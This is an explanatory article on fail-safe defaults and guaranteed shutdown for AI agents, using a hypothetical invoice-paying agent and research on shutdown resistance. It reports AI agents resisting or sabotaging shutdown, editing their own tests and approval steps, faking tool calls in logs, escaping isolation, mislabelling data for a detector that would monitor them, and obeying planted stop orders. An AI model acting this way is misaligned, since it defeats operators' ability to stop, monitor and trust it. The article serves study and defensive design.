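# Fail-safe defaults and guaranteed shutdown for AI agents that may resist control

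## What a fail-safe default is, and what changes when the system can resist

A fail-safe default is a design in which a machine or program falls into a safe condition unless something actively keeps it running. Railway engineers adopted the idea in the nineteenth century, and computer scientists applied it to software in the 1960s and 1970s. It now matters for AI agents, which are AI models connected to software that lets them send messages, move money and change records with little supervision. The people responsible for an agent may need to stop it at short notice because it has made a mistake, an attacker has taken it over, or they no longer trust it. Its designers choose in advance the safe state it should then fall into, where it does no further harm and people can take over. This is simpler to arrange for older machines, because a brake can fail but cannot work against the driver, whereas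 some AI agents in experiments have interfered with their own shutdown.

### Machines that stop when something breaks

The railway air brake descends from a design George Westinghouse patented in 1869. In the simplest kind, the driver sends compressed air down a pipe to push the brakes on, so a train with a split hose has no brakes. In the fail-safe kind, each car carries its own tank of compressed air, and full pressure in the pipe holds the brakes off. When the pressure in the pipe drops, each car uses the air in its tank to apply its brakes. The driver stops the train by letting air out of the pipe, and a split hose also stops it, even if nobody notices the split. From 1889 the British Board of Trade could order railway companies to fit passenger trains with brakes that applied themselves if the braking system failed.

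A dead man's switch guards against the failure of the operator. Someone mowing a lawn holds down a lever, and the blade stops when they let go, whether they have finished, tripped or fainted. Railways treated missing messages in a similar way. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) describes a Metropolitan Railway rule of 1898 about detonators, small explosive charges that crews clipped to the rail as a warning. A driver who set one off had to stop, then go forward cautiously, and treat the absence of any further signal as a danger signal.

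### Refusing unless something permits

In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), Saltzer and Schroeder listed fail-safe defaults among eight design principles for controlling access to a computer. They stated the principle as "Base access decisions on permission rather than exclusion" and credited E. Glaser with suggesting it ten years earlier. Under this principle, the system refuses every request unless a rule allows it.

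The designers of a program that pays a firm's suppliers could list the accounts it may pay and have it refuse all others, or list the accounts it must not pay and have it pay all others. Saltzer and Schroeder preferred a permitted list for two reasons. The first is that the designers of any large system will overlook something, and it is safer if the system denies access to whatever they missed. The second is that mistakes in a permitted list are easier to notice. A genuine supplier left off the permitted list will complain, and the firm will correct the list, whereas the program will pay a fraudulent account left off the forbidden list, and nothing in ordinary use will reveal the error.

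The program that does the checking can break too. A check is fail-closed if the system refuses an action whenever the check is missing, broken or unreachable, and fail-open if the system allows the action anyway. MITRE's *CWE-636*, an entry in a public catalogue of software and hardware weaknesses, treats failing open as a design flaw that usually arises because designers want to keep the product working, which keeps administration and support costs down. One of its examples is a network switch, which normally sends each message only to the machine that should receive it. An attacker can make the switch's address table overflow, which causes some switches to send every message to every machine. The network still works, but the attacker can read the traffic.

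Failing closed is not always safe. An electric lock that stays shut in a power cut protects the building's contents but traps people inside during a fire. Refusal is a good default only where doing nothing is harmless. Refusing to pay an invoice is mostly harmless because the payment is usually just late, but a program that halts after paying an invoice and before recording the payment leaves the firm's books wrong.

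### An office agent, its model and its harness

Suppose the firm replaces its payment program with an AI agent. The agent reads the invoices that arrive in a shared mailbox, looks up each order in the firm's database, pays through the bank's payment service, marks the order as paid and emails the supplier a confirmation. A bookkeeper checks on it a few times a day.

This agent consists of a model and a harness. The model is the trained network that turns text into more text, and the harness is the ordinary software around it. *The Last Harness You'll Ever Build* (2026) writes this as Agent = Model + Harness, and counts all code, configuration and execution logic outside the model as harness. Gertler, Novelli and Floridi (2026), in *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness*, place the harness between the model and its environment. The environment, which here includes the bank, the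 mail system and the database, is not part of the harness.

The model and the harness work in a loop. The harness sends the model an invoice and a list of tools, such as "send payment". The model returns a structured request that names a tool and fills in the account and the amount. Anthropic's developer guide *How tool use works* says, "The model never runs anything on its own." The harness reads the request, calls the bank using the firm's key, and adds the bank's reply to the text that the model receives next. The loop continues until the model returns a final answer or the harness ends the run.

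This division makes an external stop possible. Perez points out that a model's request to send an email has no effect until the program that holds the email account carries it out. Output in which a model refuses to shut down likewise has no effect unless a program acts on it. The harness is conventional software, so the firm can cancel a key, close an account or cut a connection, whatever text the model produces.

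The firm may not control all of the harness, however. Tools such as web search and code execution can run on the model provider's servers, and Anthropic notes that one request may set off several searches or code runs before any response comes back. The firm's software takes no part in those steps and cannot stop the agent between them, so the provider has to supply that stop.

A more serious difficulty arises when the agent can change its own harness. Coding agents already write some of their own harness code and configuration. Gertler and colleagues describe how control could be lost gradually through changes that may each look minor, a pattern they call "progressive envelope degradation". In their example, an agent edits a test so that it accepts incomplete work, then gives a new tool permission to write, then switches off the approval step that governed the tool. The office agent would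 be vulnerable to this if it could edit the folder containing its permissions file.

It also matters whether a limit is an instruction or an enforced permission. An instruction not to make payments above £5,000 is text that the model takes into account, whereas a bank that rejects such payments enforces the limit whatever the model makes of the text. Gertler and colleagues insist on this distinction. They also cite preliminary experiments in which OpenAI found that its models' tendency to attack computers outside the scope of a test could fall more than a hundredfold when it replaced the research set-up with the harness and standing instructions of a released product. The figure applies to one evaluation and does not separate the effect of the harness from that of the instructions, but it is still a good reason to judge a model's safety together with its harness and instructions.

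### Malfunction, disregard and opposition

The design has to work whether the agent malfunctions, ignores a stop command because it is finishing a task, or acts to prevent the stop.

A malfunctioning office agent might send the same payment every minute because of a bug. It might also drift, taking one sensible-looking step after another until it has gone well beyond its task. Perez considers drift the more common failure in realistic settings. The agent isn't acting against the stop mechanism in either case, so a fail-safe default like the air brake's is enough, provided that someone or something notices the trouble or the agent's permission to continue expires.

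Disregard is easiest to see when the stop order goes through the model. The bookkeeper types "stop" into the chat window. The harness passes this to the model as text, alongside the instruction to clear the day's invoices, and the model produces twelve more payment requests before reporting that it has finished. The agent hasn't tampered with the stop mechanism, but the mechanism works only if the model complies. A button that makes the harness discard all further payment requests would have stopped the payments whatever the model produced.

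Opposition means that the agent acts against the shutdown mechanism itself. It might edit the script that would end its run, start a second copy of itself under another account, or email a manager to say that the bookkeeper gave the order by mistake. The agent need not be hostile to do this. Perez reports experiments by Schlatter and colleagues in which models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism to finish their assigned work. Disregard and opposition can therefore have the same motive. Both count as shutdown resistance, which means continuing after an authorised stop or acting to prevent one.

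Older safety engineering does not account for machines that oppose being stopped. As Perez observes, a train resists stopping only through its momentum. The law has been able to assume that people may scheme against a stop but machines will not. Even when Volkswagen's diesel cars cheated in emissions tests, the company's managers and engineers were behind the scheme. Saltzer and Schroeder made a related point about the many computer systems of their day that had features to prevent mistakes. They thought it would be wrong to claim that these features provided any security, because a determined user could get past them. Similarly, a stop button that works in every accident may fail against an agent that looks for a way around it.

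Industrial plants have already faced this problem with human attackers. In 2017 investigators found malicious software, later named Triton, in a Saudi petrochemical plant. It was designed to reprogram the safety controllers, the devices that bring the plant to a safe state when a reading crosses a threshold. According to Perez, the software was discovered only because it accidentally shut the plant down. The controllers happened to fail safe, but a fail-safe default gives no protection once an attacker can rewrite it.

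Operators will rarely know in advance which of these cases they will face. A shutdown mechanism that works when an agent opposes it will generally also handle disregard and most malfunctions, so opposition is the sensible case to design for wherever an agent could do serious damage.

### Inside the agent's preferences or outside its reach

A developer can try to train the agent to accept a stop order, or at least to have preferences under which it gains nothing by fighting one. These preferences would be part of the model, so the agent would stop in any harness, even if it had escaped the firm's systems to somewhere the firm could not cancel its keys. But it is hard to know whether the training has worked. Good behaviour in tests is some evidence, but models often suspect that they are being tested, and a model that behaves well for that reason may behave differently in real use.

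The alternative is to put the shutdown control where the agent cannot reach it. *AI Kill Switches* (Ji, Feldgoise, Miller and colleagues, 2026) describes controls at many levels, from chips and data centres to networks and software, each with an owner who can operate it. For the office agent, the bank can cancel the payment key, the mail administrator can suspend the account, and the model's provider can cut off access. None of these steps needs the agent's cooperation. But an external control stops only what passes through it. If an agent has escaped without its operator's knowledge, Ji and colleagues expect that stopping it may take a combination of broader controls, with more coordination between their owners and more disruption to everyone else.

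Perez cites theoretical work in which agents that meet seemingly modest conditions of rationality often have an incentive to interfere with the shutdown button. He concludes that a stop must rest on external controls that the agent cannot alter, disable or circumvent. This seems right for the office agent, because everything it does runs through three accounts that the firm can list. The argument weakens as agents gain the ability to run arbitrary code, create accounts and find flaws in other people's software, because it becomes harder to list every route through which they can act. An agent's willingness to stop may then be the only safeguard that still works, which is a reason to pursue it even if nobody can yet rely on it.

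### What a guarantee means

No stop mechanism works under all circumstances, so a guarantee here means a conclusion that holds if stated assumptions hold. Suppose the firm wants to be sure that it can stop the office agent's payments. It could reason from three assumptions:

1. The bank rejects every payment request that does not carry a valid key.
2. The agent can obtain no key other than the one in its harness.
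3. The bank cancels that key within *d* seconds of a stop order, and the agent cannot block or reverse the order.

If all three hold, the bank accepts no payment from the agent later than *d* seconds after the order, whatever the model outputs. Because this conclusion covers every possible output, it does not depend on what the model prefers, how capable it is or whether it understands what is happening.

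The conclusion's trusted base is the hardware, software and people that must work correctly for it to hold. Here the base includes the bank's key-checking software, the channel that carries the stop order and every employee who handles keys. The second assumption is the easiest to break. If a colleague once emailed a spare key to the shared mailbox, the agent can read it, and the guarantee fails even though the bank and the stop button work correctly. The guarantee also does not recall a payment that the bank has already accepted or prevent the agent from emailing the bookkeeper to ask for a manual payment.

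If a shutdown mechanism depends on the agent's preferences, its trusted base includes the model. Saltzer and Schroeder advised designers to keep protection mechanisms small and simple, because flaws in them don't show in normal use and finding them requires inspecting the software line by line. Nobody can inspect a large neural network that way. They also warned that a narrow focus on mechanisms, especially ones that are logically impossible to defeat, can produce false confidence in the system as a whole.

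Records belong in the trusted base whenever people rely on them to decide whether a stop is needed or has worked. Gertler and colleagues point out that an agent able to disable an approval step could also leave the change out of the log, and they want every description of a harness to state the boundary at which observation and enforcement can be trusted. Their example comes from July 2026, when OpenAI's models broke out of isolation during an internal test of their hacking abilities. An independent investigation found that agents had shared techniques for faking tool calls, so that the recorded commands differed from the ones that ran. About 7% of the transcripts the investigators evaluated contained such fakes, all small in scale.

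Assumptions can fail even without an opponent. In July 2013 an engineer parked a train carrying 7.7 million litres of crude oil on a slope above the Quebec town of Lac-Mégantic. As Perez recounts, he set too few hand brakes to hold the train by themselves, so it also depended on air brakes, which needed a running locomotive to supply the air. That night the locomotive caught fire. Firefighters shut off its fuel, and the air pressure slowly leaked away. The train rolled into the town and derailed, and the fire and explosions killed forty-seven people.

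## Why an agent might resist a stop, and how often current agents do

An agent with a task can have a reason to avoid being stopped even if nobody gave it a goal of surviving, because it cannot finish the task once it is off. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro made this argument in 2008 and the philosopher Nick Bostrom restated it in 2012, long before any agent was capable enough to test it on. In recent tests of agents built from language models, some stopped every time and others carried on in about nine trials out of ten. The wording of the order strongly affected how often they stopped.

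### Staying on as a means to an end

According to *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (Chin, 2026), Omohundro used economic reasoning to argue that an efficient goal-directed system would tend to acquire the same four aims whatever its main goal: to become more efficient, to protect its goal from change, to gather resources and to avoid destruction or shutdown. Nobody has to program these aims in. For example, a chess program built only to win has a reason to stay on during a game, because it can't win after someone switches it off. Bostrom called this pattern instrumental convergence because agents with very different final goals converge on the same instrumental goals, which are goals that serve as means to something else.

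The incentive is easy to put into numbers. Suppose that for the office agent, running until the invoices are done is worth 10 and a stop partway through is worth 2. If the agent leaves the stop mechanism alone, the bookkeeper will stop it with probability 0.6. If it interferes, the probability falls to 0.1. The expected values are:

- Leave the mechanism alone: 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 2 = 5.2
- Interfere: 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 2 = 9.2

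The gain of 4 is the fall in the chance of a stop (0.5) multiplied by the value the agent would lose if stopped (8). An agent that maximises expected value would therefore interfere even if it lost up to 4 in value by doing so. It would gain nothing from interfering if it valued running and stopping equally, which is the idea behind training agents to be neutral about shutdown. It would also gain nothing if interference could not change the chance of a stop, for instance because only the bank could operate the control. It would leave the mechanism alone if it assigned a penalty of more than 4 to disobeying the bookkeeper.

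The main gap in the general argument is that resisting a stop can conflict with an agent's other goals. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, divides Bostrom's thesis into two claims: that certain things, such as staying on, would raise the chance of achieving a wide range of goals, and that many intelligent agents will therefore pursue those things. Thorstad objects that the second claim doesn't follow from the first, because an agent usually has several goals and won't sacrifice all the others to one. Money would help him with many of his own goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law. So the argument establishes that an agent has a reason to resist a stop, but whether the agent acts on that reason depends on what else it cares about.

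### Thornley's first theorem

The sum above assumes an agent that maximises expected value. In *The shutdown problem*, Thornley (2024) proved a related result for a wider class of agents. He gives the example of MuZero, a game-playing program from DeepMind that doesn't know it has an off switch and could not reach it, so whether it shuts down depends only on the people in charge. If an agent knows about the switch and can disable it, the outcome also depends on the agent's preferences. For Thornley, an agent has preferences if it chooses as though it had them, whether or not it has conscious wants.

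The theorem concerns a moment at which the agent can do one of three things about a shutdown button: leave it alone, try to prevent people from pressing it, or try to bring about a press. These actions change the probability of a press and nothing else. Thornley makes six assumptions about the agent:

1. Its preference between two options doesn't depend on which other options are available.
2. Its preferences are transitive: if it likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, it likes A at least as much as C.
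3. It prefers a higher chance of the better of two outcomes.
4. It doesn't mind if probability moves between outcomes that it ranks equally.
5. It predicts what it would choose at the next step and judges its present actions by that prediction.
6. It doesn't care in itself whether it has tampered with the button, only about what follows.

If all six assumptions hold, an agent that prefers what it expects with the button unpressed will reliably try to prevent a press, and an agent with the opposite preference will reliably try to cause one. Under the sixth assumption, tampering matters to the agent only because it changes the chance of a press, so the third assumption determines whether it tampers. The specific numbers 10 and 2 don't matter, because the agent only has to rank running above stopping.

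Thornley's second theorem suggests that agents discriminating enough to be useful will often have such a ranking. Under his third, agents patient enough to be useful will make sacrifices early on to control the button later, and more patient agents will make larger ones. He offers the theorems mainly as a guide for designers. To be sure that an agent won't tamper with its button, a designer has to be sure that it breaks at least one of the theorems' conditions. On a first look, Thornley found no condition that designers could clearly train a useful agent to break and whose violation would clearly keep the agent open to shutdown.

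In a second paper, *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026), Thorstad objects that the theorem describes an agent that nobody has asked to stop. His dog would rather eat what it finds on a walk than leave it, but prefers to drop it once he tells it to. A request could change an artificial agent's choice in two ways. First, the request is evidence that something is wrong, so the agent may lower its estimate of the value of continuing. If the bookkeeper's order led the office agent to revise the value of running from 10 to −5, leaving the mechanism alone would be worth −0.8 and interfering −4.3, so the agent would have no reason to interfere. Second, the agent may care about people's wishes as such. It would then prefer obeying an order to evading it even if the consequences were the same, which violates the sixth assumption.

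Neither point contradicts the theorem. In the first case the agent's preference has reversed, and in the second one of the theorem's conditions fails, which is what Thornley asks designers to bring about. Thornley and Thorstad disagree about how easily designers can do this. Thornley thinks it may be hard to make agents that always do what people want, because human preferences are complex and because deep learning is a vast process of trial and error whose results its engineers barely understand. Thorstad reports that Thornley also argues it would be difficult to train a specific aversion to tampering. Thorstad replies that an agent can fall well short of perfect obedience and still care enough about people not to cause a catastrophe after they have emphatically warned it.

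Thorstad's argument is most convincing for the case he has in mind, a request to stop an agent that is about to cause an existential catastrophe. It is less reassuring about routine stops, because a plain "stop" from the bookkeeper carries little information about danger, and an agent confident that the bookkeeper was mistaken would hardly revise its estimate. Thorstad also expects few people to dispute that some leading future systems will probably resist shutdown in some situations unless someone intervenes. Even resistance limited to some situations is a problem for a firm that wants to halt a mistaken payment run.

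### Situations that training did not cover

An agent could behave perfectly throughout training and still avoid shutdown later. In *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, Krakovna and Kramar (2023) studied how likely this is for agents trained by reinforcement learning, which gives agents numerical rewards for what they do. They start from the idea that the same behaviour can fit many goals. In the video game CoinRun, for example, the coin was always at the end of the level during training, so an agent pursuing the coin would have earned the same rewards as one pursuing the end of the level. When researchers later put the coin elsewhere, the trained agent ignored it and ran to the end.

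Krakovna and Kramar consider every goal for which the agent's training behaviour was optimal, where a goal is a list of rewards, one for each state. They then place the agent in a new situation where one action shuts it down permanently and other actions lead to states it can visit repeatedly. Suppose one goal gives 10 for being shut down and 1 for some other state, and the agent values a reward at 0.8 of what it would be worth one step earlier. Returning to the other state at every step is worth 1 + 0.8 + 0.64 + ... = 5, so the agent prefers the 10 for shutting down. If the two rewards are swapped, shutting down is worth 1 and returning is worth 50, so the agent prefers to avoid shutdown.

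The new list fits the training record just as well as the old one, because the agent never visited either state in training. So for every state the agent can keep returning to, each goal that favours shutdown has a counterpart that opposes shutdown. With *n* such states, at least *n*/(*n* + 1) of the goals lead the agent to avoid shutdown, or 90% if *n* is nine. More states qualify as the agent becomes more patient.

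This proportion is a probability only if training is equally likely to leave the agent with any of the goals that fit. Thorstad rejects that assumption. He imagines a person who finds someone's pet albino snake unattended. The person could steal it, kill it or frighten children with it, but having all these options doesn't make them much less likely to walk away, because they have learned from other situations that stealing is wrong. Thorstad argues that current models generalise similarly, by learning to represent features such as theft and danger and applying what they have learned to new cases.

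Krakovna and Kramar list the random choice of goal among their simplifying assumptions, along with the condition that the agent can reach no familiar state from the new one, and they call for research into how likely these assumptions are to hold. The theorem depends mostly on the random choice, so it is weak evidence about today's language-model agents. It also treats shutdown as one of the agent's own actions, so it does not cover an operator ordering a shutdown or an agent tampering with that order. It still supports the narrower point that good behaviour in training is consistent with many goals, some of which favour avoiding shutdown elsewhere. Thorstad accepts the related concern that training may include too few shutdown requests for agents to learn from, and he welcomes proposals to add more.

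### A shutdown in the middle of a maths test

The best-known experiment is in *Incomplete tasks induce shutdown resistance in some frontier LLMs* (2026), by Jeremy Schlatter, Benjamin Weinstein-Raun and Jeffrey Ladish of Palisade Research. As Thorstad describes it, they gave thirteen models a series of maths problems, which the models fetched one at a time by running a command. Partway through, each model received a message that running the command again would shut it down. The researchers counted a model as resisting if it still answered later problems. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 resisted in 88% to 95% of trials.

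Those figures come from trials in which the models were not told to allow the shutdown. When the user's message told them to comply, resistance fell to 0% in GPT-5 and 2% in o3, but only to 72% in Grok 4. Grok 4 still resisted in 67% of trials when the researchers made clear that it should shut down even if this interfered with its task, but in only 2% when they wrote that the instruction "should take priority over literally any other instruction". *SurvAIval* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a later study of self-preservation, notes that resistance in the same experiment also depended on where the instruction appeared in the prompt, and that models that already resisted did so modestly more often when told they would never run again.

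A small change of wording could thus turn a model that usually resisted into one that almost never did. In *Self-preservation or instruction ambiguity?*, Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2025) of Google DeepMind took this as a sign that the models had misunderstood what the user wanted. They rebuilt the test for Gemini 2.5 Pro and ran 1,000 episodes of each version. Their measure was stricter, counting the model as compliant only if it immediately used the command that triggered the shutdown. Gemini complied in 7% of episodes with the original instructions and in 84% when warned in advance that it must allow a shutdown. When the instructions said that shutdown took precedence over the task and explained what to do, it complied every time.

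Rajamanoharan and Nanda then gave Gemini a stronger reason to resist by telling it that it was about to be wiped and replaced by a newer model. It still complied in all 1,000 episodes, and OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini made no attempt to avoid shutdown in 500. All three models also complied every time when the shutdown came after they had handed in their answers. Judging by its written reasoning, Gemini often took the shutdown message for part of a puzzle. This interpretation appeared in 33% of the non-compliant episodes with the original instructions, and in 89% of the far fewer that remained after the advance warning.

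They concluded that the test gives little evidence of a drive to survive and better evidence of accident risk, in which unclear instructions cause harm that neither the user nor the model intended. They did not present their wording as a general fix. They did not test Grok 4, the model that had resisted most strongly, and Palisade's clarified instructions worked less well in their set-up than their own wording did.

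In the discussion under the post, one of the researchers said a model might keep itself running either because a shutdown would prevent the task in its instructions or because training had given it a general tendency to preserve itself. He thought the first explanation accounted for the results, and he found it less worrying because a user could tell the model that shutdown comes before everything else. A critic answered that instrumental convergence requires only the first. An agent that works out afresh in every session that a shutdown would prevent its task will resist every time, even with no lasting wish to survive. The critic also doubted that people could write an explicit exception for every harmful step that might help with a task.

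The experiment fits both views. The critic's worry matters more for designing stop mechanisms, because an operator in an emergency can't count on having tuned the wording for that model in that situation.

In June 2026, Thorstad wrote that the study did little to show that shutdown would fail in a catastrophe. The task could cause no serious harm, the persistent resistance came largely from Grok 4, and clearer instructions had eliminated resistance in the models DeepMind tested. He also cautioned against drawing broad conclusions from one study of one task. Newer experiments partly address that last concern.

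### Stop orders in the middle of ordinary work

*ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, October 2026) describes a way to turn any record of an agent's work into a shutdown test. The method cuts the record off at some point, inserts a stop order, and tests how a model responds. The study used 50 items each from SWE-bench Verified (faults to repair in real software), Terminal-Bench 2 (command-line tasks) and SWE-chat (recorded sessions between developers and coding agents). Seven models each received six differently worded stop orders at each of ten points in every item, for a total of 63,000 tests.

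The models could stop, postpone, refuse, or ask the surrounding software to verify by digital signature that the order came from the authorised operator. Biyani and colleagues counted a response as non-compliant if the model postponed, refused or carried on working. The non-compliance rate across all seven models was 0.8% on SWE-bench, 3.6% on Terminal-Bench and 1.4% on SWE-chat. Some models did far worse. Qwen 3.8 27B failed to comply in 11.7% of the Terminal-Bench tests, and in 18.2% of the SWE-chat tests that used the plainest order, "Stop now, please". GPT-5.6-Sol and Fable 5 stayed at or below 0.3% on all three.

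In most non-compliant responses on the first two collections, the model issued the next command in its task without refusing. A monitor that looked only for explicit refusals and postponements would have missed most of them. On SWE-chat, however, 70.5% of non-compliant responses explicitly postponed or refused, and 60.8% came after the software had confirmed that the order was genuine. Some may have been mistakes, since in 18.5% of them the model agreed to stop but chose the action for postponing.

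A separate model labelled the reasons agents gave for not complying. On Terminal-Bench, the most common was suspicion of the order, at 38.6% of non-compliant responses, although few of those agents used the signature check. In another 22.0%, the agent put the task first. This was the most common reason on SWE-chat, at 25.8%. On SWE-bench, about half the non-compliant responses gave no reason, and 14.4% described the work as nearly finished. Resistance on SWE-bench also rose towards the end of the session, from 0.3% to 1.2%.

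One of the six orders told the agent to stop because it had used 95% of its token budget, the amount of text it was allowed to process. Kimi K3 responded, "I need to quickly apply the fix before running out of budget". It treated the order to stop as a reason to hurry. If the budget had been enforced, stopping would not have depended on the model's judgement.

### Genuine orders and planted ones

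Biyani and colleagues had earlier run the test without the signature check, so the order arrived as plain text that anyone could have written. They also hid false orders in files and database results that the agents read while working, and the correct response to these was to keep working. The table shows the results on Terminal-Bench.

| Model | Did not comply with a genuine order it could verify | Did not comply with a genuine order it could not verify | Stopped for a planted order |
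|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

The runs without a signature check used one point in each task instead of ten, so the first two columns are not perfectly comparable. Even so, the increases for Qwen, Kimi and Fable 5 are too large to ignore. They are partly defensible, because an agent that reads an unsigned order mid-task may be right to distrust it. Fable 5 ignored nearly a quarter of the genuine orders it couldn't verify, but it obeyed only one planted order. In contrast, Gemini 3.1 Pro obeyed almost every genuine order and most of the false ones.

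The office agent would face the same difficulty. If it obeyed every stop order it read, anyone could halt the firm's payments by writing one on an invoice. But if it ignored such text, it might also ignore the bookkeeper. A signature check helps the agent recognise genuine orders, but some models carried on after the check had succeeded. A stop button in the harness avoids both problems, as long as only authorised people can press it.

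### What the rates reveal about motive

Palisade's test put shutdown in direct conflict with a task. *The Shadow Self* (Chen, Su and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 agents under less pressure. Its benchmark, IMPRESS, puts agents in realistic workplace situations that contain no malicious instruction and always leave at least one safe way to deal with the problem. Another model judged whether each agent took a particular harmful action, such as deceiving someone or disclosing private data. On average, the agents did so in 20.9% of cases overall, 15.8% of those built around a threat of shutdown or restriction, and 26.0% of those where a harmful shortcut would save effort.

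Chen and colleagues suggest that the shutdown figure, 15.8%, is lower because safety training has concentrated on that danger. The figure counts harmful actions in situations involving shutdown, and many of those actions are not refusals to stop, so it can't be compared with the rates from ShutdownMod. It does suggest that a threat to the agent leads to bad behaviour less often than an easy shortcut does.

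Zhang and colleagues (November 2026) looked for self-preservation more directly. In their scenarios, a simulated person asks an agent to make a decision about itself, such as whether to shut down, hand its work to a replacement or give up access to a system. Agents showed self-preservation in 26.4% of 6,944 episodes across 15 models, with rates from 4% for Gemini 4 Argon to 64% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The definition is broad enough to include an agent that protests and then complies, and one that hands the decision back to the person who delegated it. However, in 70% of the cases counted as self-preservation, the person did not get the outcome they needed.

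In their stated reasons, agents mentioned their own fate in 37% of the cases, the task in 30% and other people in 19%. A stated reason may not be the real cause, so Zhang and colleagues also compared pairs of scenarios that differed only in who would bear the consequences. One agent had to label transcripts for training a deception detector. It mislabelled deceptive transcripts in 21% of episodes when the detector would monitor the agent itself, and in 7% when it would monitor another agent or a human employee. Loyalty to a task doesn't easily explain this difference. Another agent had to uninstall itself and delete its memory. It showed self-preservation in 10% of episodes, but in 54% when the memory also held the only copy of a free clinic's notes. In the second case, the agent seems to have been protecting the clinic.

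Replacing permanent deletion with restriction also reduced the share of episodes in which self-preservation blocked the outcome, from 24% to 12%. This seems to conflict with Rajamanoharan and Nanda's finding that Gemini complied even when it was about to be wiped, but they had given Gemini an explicit order of priority, whereas the people in these scenarios left the decision to the agent. What happens to the agent may matter mainly when its instructions leave it room to choose.

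The experiments point to several motives for resisting a stop. Concern for the task is the best documented, and there is some sign that agents treat threats to themselves differently. None of the experiments shows that an agent values its survival for its own sake, but none rules it out. ShutdownMod tested only goals given in the agents' prompts, so it could not detect a goal acquired in training.

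### From test rates to deployment

Biyani and colleagues checked how easily an agent might recognise their tests by asking two other models to estimate the probability that each transcript came from an evaluation. The estimates averaged 0.95 for SWE-bench and 0.98 for Terminal-Bench. The SWE-chat average was 0.79, slightly below the 0.81 for transcripts from real use. The SWE-chat rate of 1.4% is therefore the least likely to depend on agents noticing the test, although these models' ability to recognise a test is only a rough guide to the agents' own ability. Zhang and colleagues found that telling agents they were in an evaluation reduced self-preservation only from 68% to 60%, so test recognition probably doesn't explain most of the behaviour.

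A failure rate of 1.4% would mean about 14 failures in every 1,000 stop orders, but an operator's actual rate could differ. The figure is an average over seven models, four of which always complied on SWE-chat. All of the tasks were software work, and an agent that pays invoices could do better or worse. The tests also end once the model has responded, so they don't show whether a real process would end and stay ended. And because every test begins with a stop order, an agent that persuaded its operator never to give one would score as fully compliant.

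The results support making the stop happen by default. In twelve of Zhang and colleagues' scenarios, the agent had to carry out the required step itself, and 82% of the cases of self-preservation prevented the step, often because the agent agreed and then did nothing. In another version, the step was already scheduled and would go ahead unless the agent interfered. Self-preservation was slightly more common in this version, at 35% of episodes against 30%, but fewer than half of those cases blocked the step. Most of the agents that objected did so openly, and some cancelled the scheduled job, which they could do only because they had access to it.

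## Choosing the safe state and reaching it in time

Designers of a default stop have to choose the state it leaves the system in. Turning everything off can do damage if it interrupts work halfway through. Engineers who build machines, chemical plants and aircraft have long experience of choosing a better safe state and making sure the system can still reach it. Much of what they do applies to AI agents, provided that the agent has no part in carrying out the stop.

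### When switching off does harm

A program that records a stock transfer between two warehouses might subtract 500 units from the first warehouse's count and then add them to the second's. If someone kills it between the two steps, the records are 500 units short. A trading agent might buy shares and plan to limit the risk with a second trade. If it stops after the first, its owner is left with a risky position that nobody is watching.

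Physical machines can also become dangerous when they lose power or stop abruptly. A crane that loses power could drop its load, so European Union machinery law requires lifting machines to keep loads from falling freely even when the power fails. If a machine with power-assisted steering loses power, the driver must still be able to steer until the machine stops. In a chemical plant, as Perez explains, the running process can itself control heat, pressure and reactive material, so stopping it abruptly may cause the release that the operators wanted to prevent.

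A stop can also come too late to help the people who depend on a system. Perez imagines an agent that diverts electricity from the desalination plants supplying most of a country's drinking water. Halting the agent doesn't restart the plants, which take days to recover. He proposes requiring hospitals, banks and utilities to maintain a minimum service while an AI system is out of action, enough to triage patients or authorise payments. According to *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), the usual argument for an off switch assumes that people can identify the dangerous activity in time, trace it to components they can reach, and interrupt it without creating a greater hazard.

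A safe state also has to last. The train at Lac-Mégantic had stopped, but it stayed in place only as long as a locomotive kept running. After the disaster, regulators concentrated on how crews secure stopped trains. Transport Canada, for example, banned crews from leaving a locomotive unattended on a main track while it was coupled to loaded tank cars of dangerous goods. An agent might not stay stopped either. Many computer systems automatically restart any program that ends unexpectedly, so killing the agent's process could stop it for only a few seconds.

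### Escalators, process plants, railways and agents

Perez divides stops into four types, each with a typical case. The escalator is the simplest case because the danger is visible, anyone can press the button, and pressing it usually makes riders safer. But an emergency stop is abrupt enough to injure people, so engineers use a gradual "glide stop" for ordinary halts.

A process plant has to stop in a set order. Trained operators follow written procedures, and automatic safety controllers like the ones the Triton malware targeted serve as a backup. In a common design, a loss of power or signal also moves the plant towards its safe state.

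A stopped train is an obstacle to the one behind it, so the Metropolitan Railway's 1898 rules sent the rear guard at least three-quarters of a mile back along the line to lay detonators. Where a train stops also matters. On current trains, the passenger alarm applies the brakes at a platform, but between stations the driver can continue to the next platform, where people can get off safely. At Holland Park station in London in 2013, smoke filled a carriage and passengers pulled the alarm. The alarm worked, but nobody told the passengers. They saw no response and couldn't open the doors, so about thirteen of them climbed out onto the track.

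An AI agent can present all these difficulties at once, and it may also work around the stop. Its model, harness and tools may run on different firms' computers. Requests the model has already issued may still go through after someone stops it. If someone cuts off one tool, the harness may retry or use another. Cutting the power may corrupt the logs people need to find out what happened. None of these measures recalls a sent message or reverses a completed payment.

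The office agent is most like the process plant. The firm can stop it at any time, but the order of the shutdown steps determines whether the accounts are correct afterwards. If other programs, such as one that orders new stock, act on those accounts, the firm must also warn them, as a railway must warn trains coming up behind one that has stopped.

### Three ways to stop a machine

Two international machinery standards, IEC 60204-1 and ISO 13850, distinguish three categories of stop. According to Schneider Electric, designers choose among them by assessing each machine's risks.

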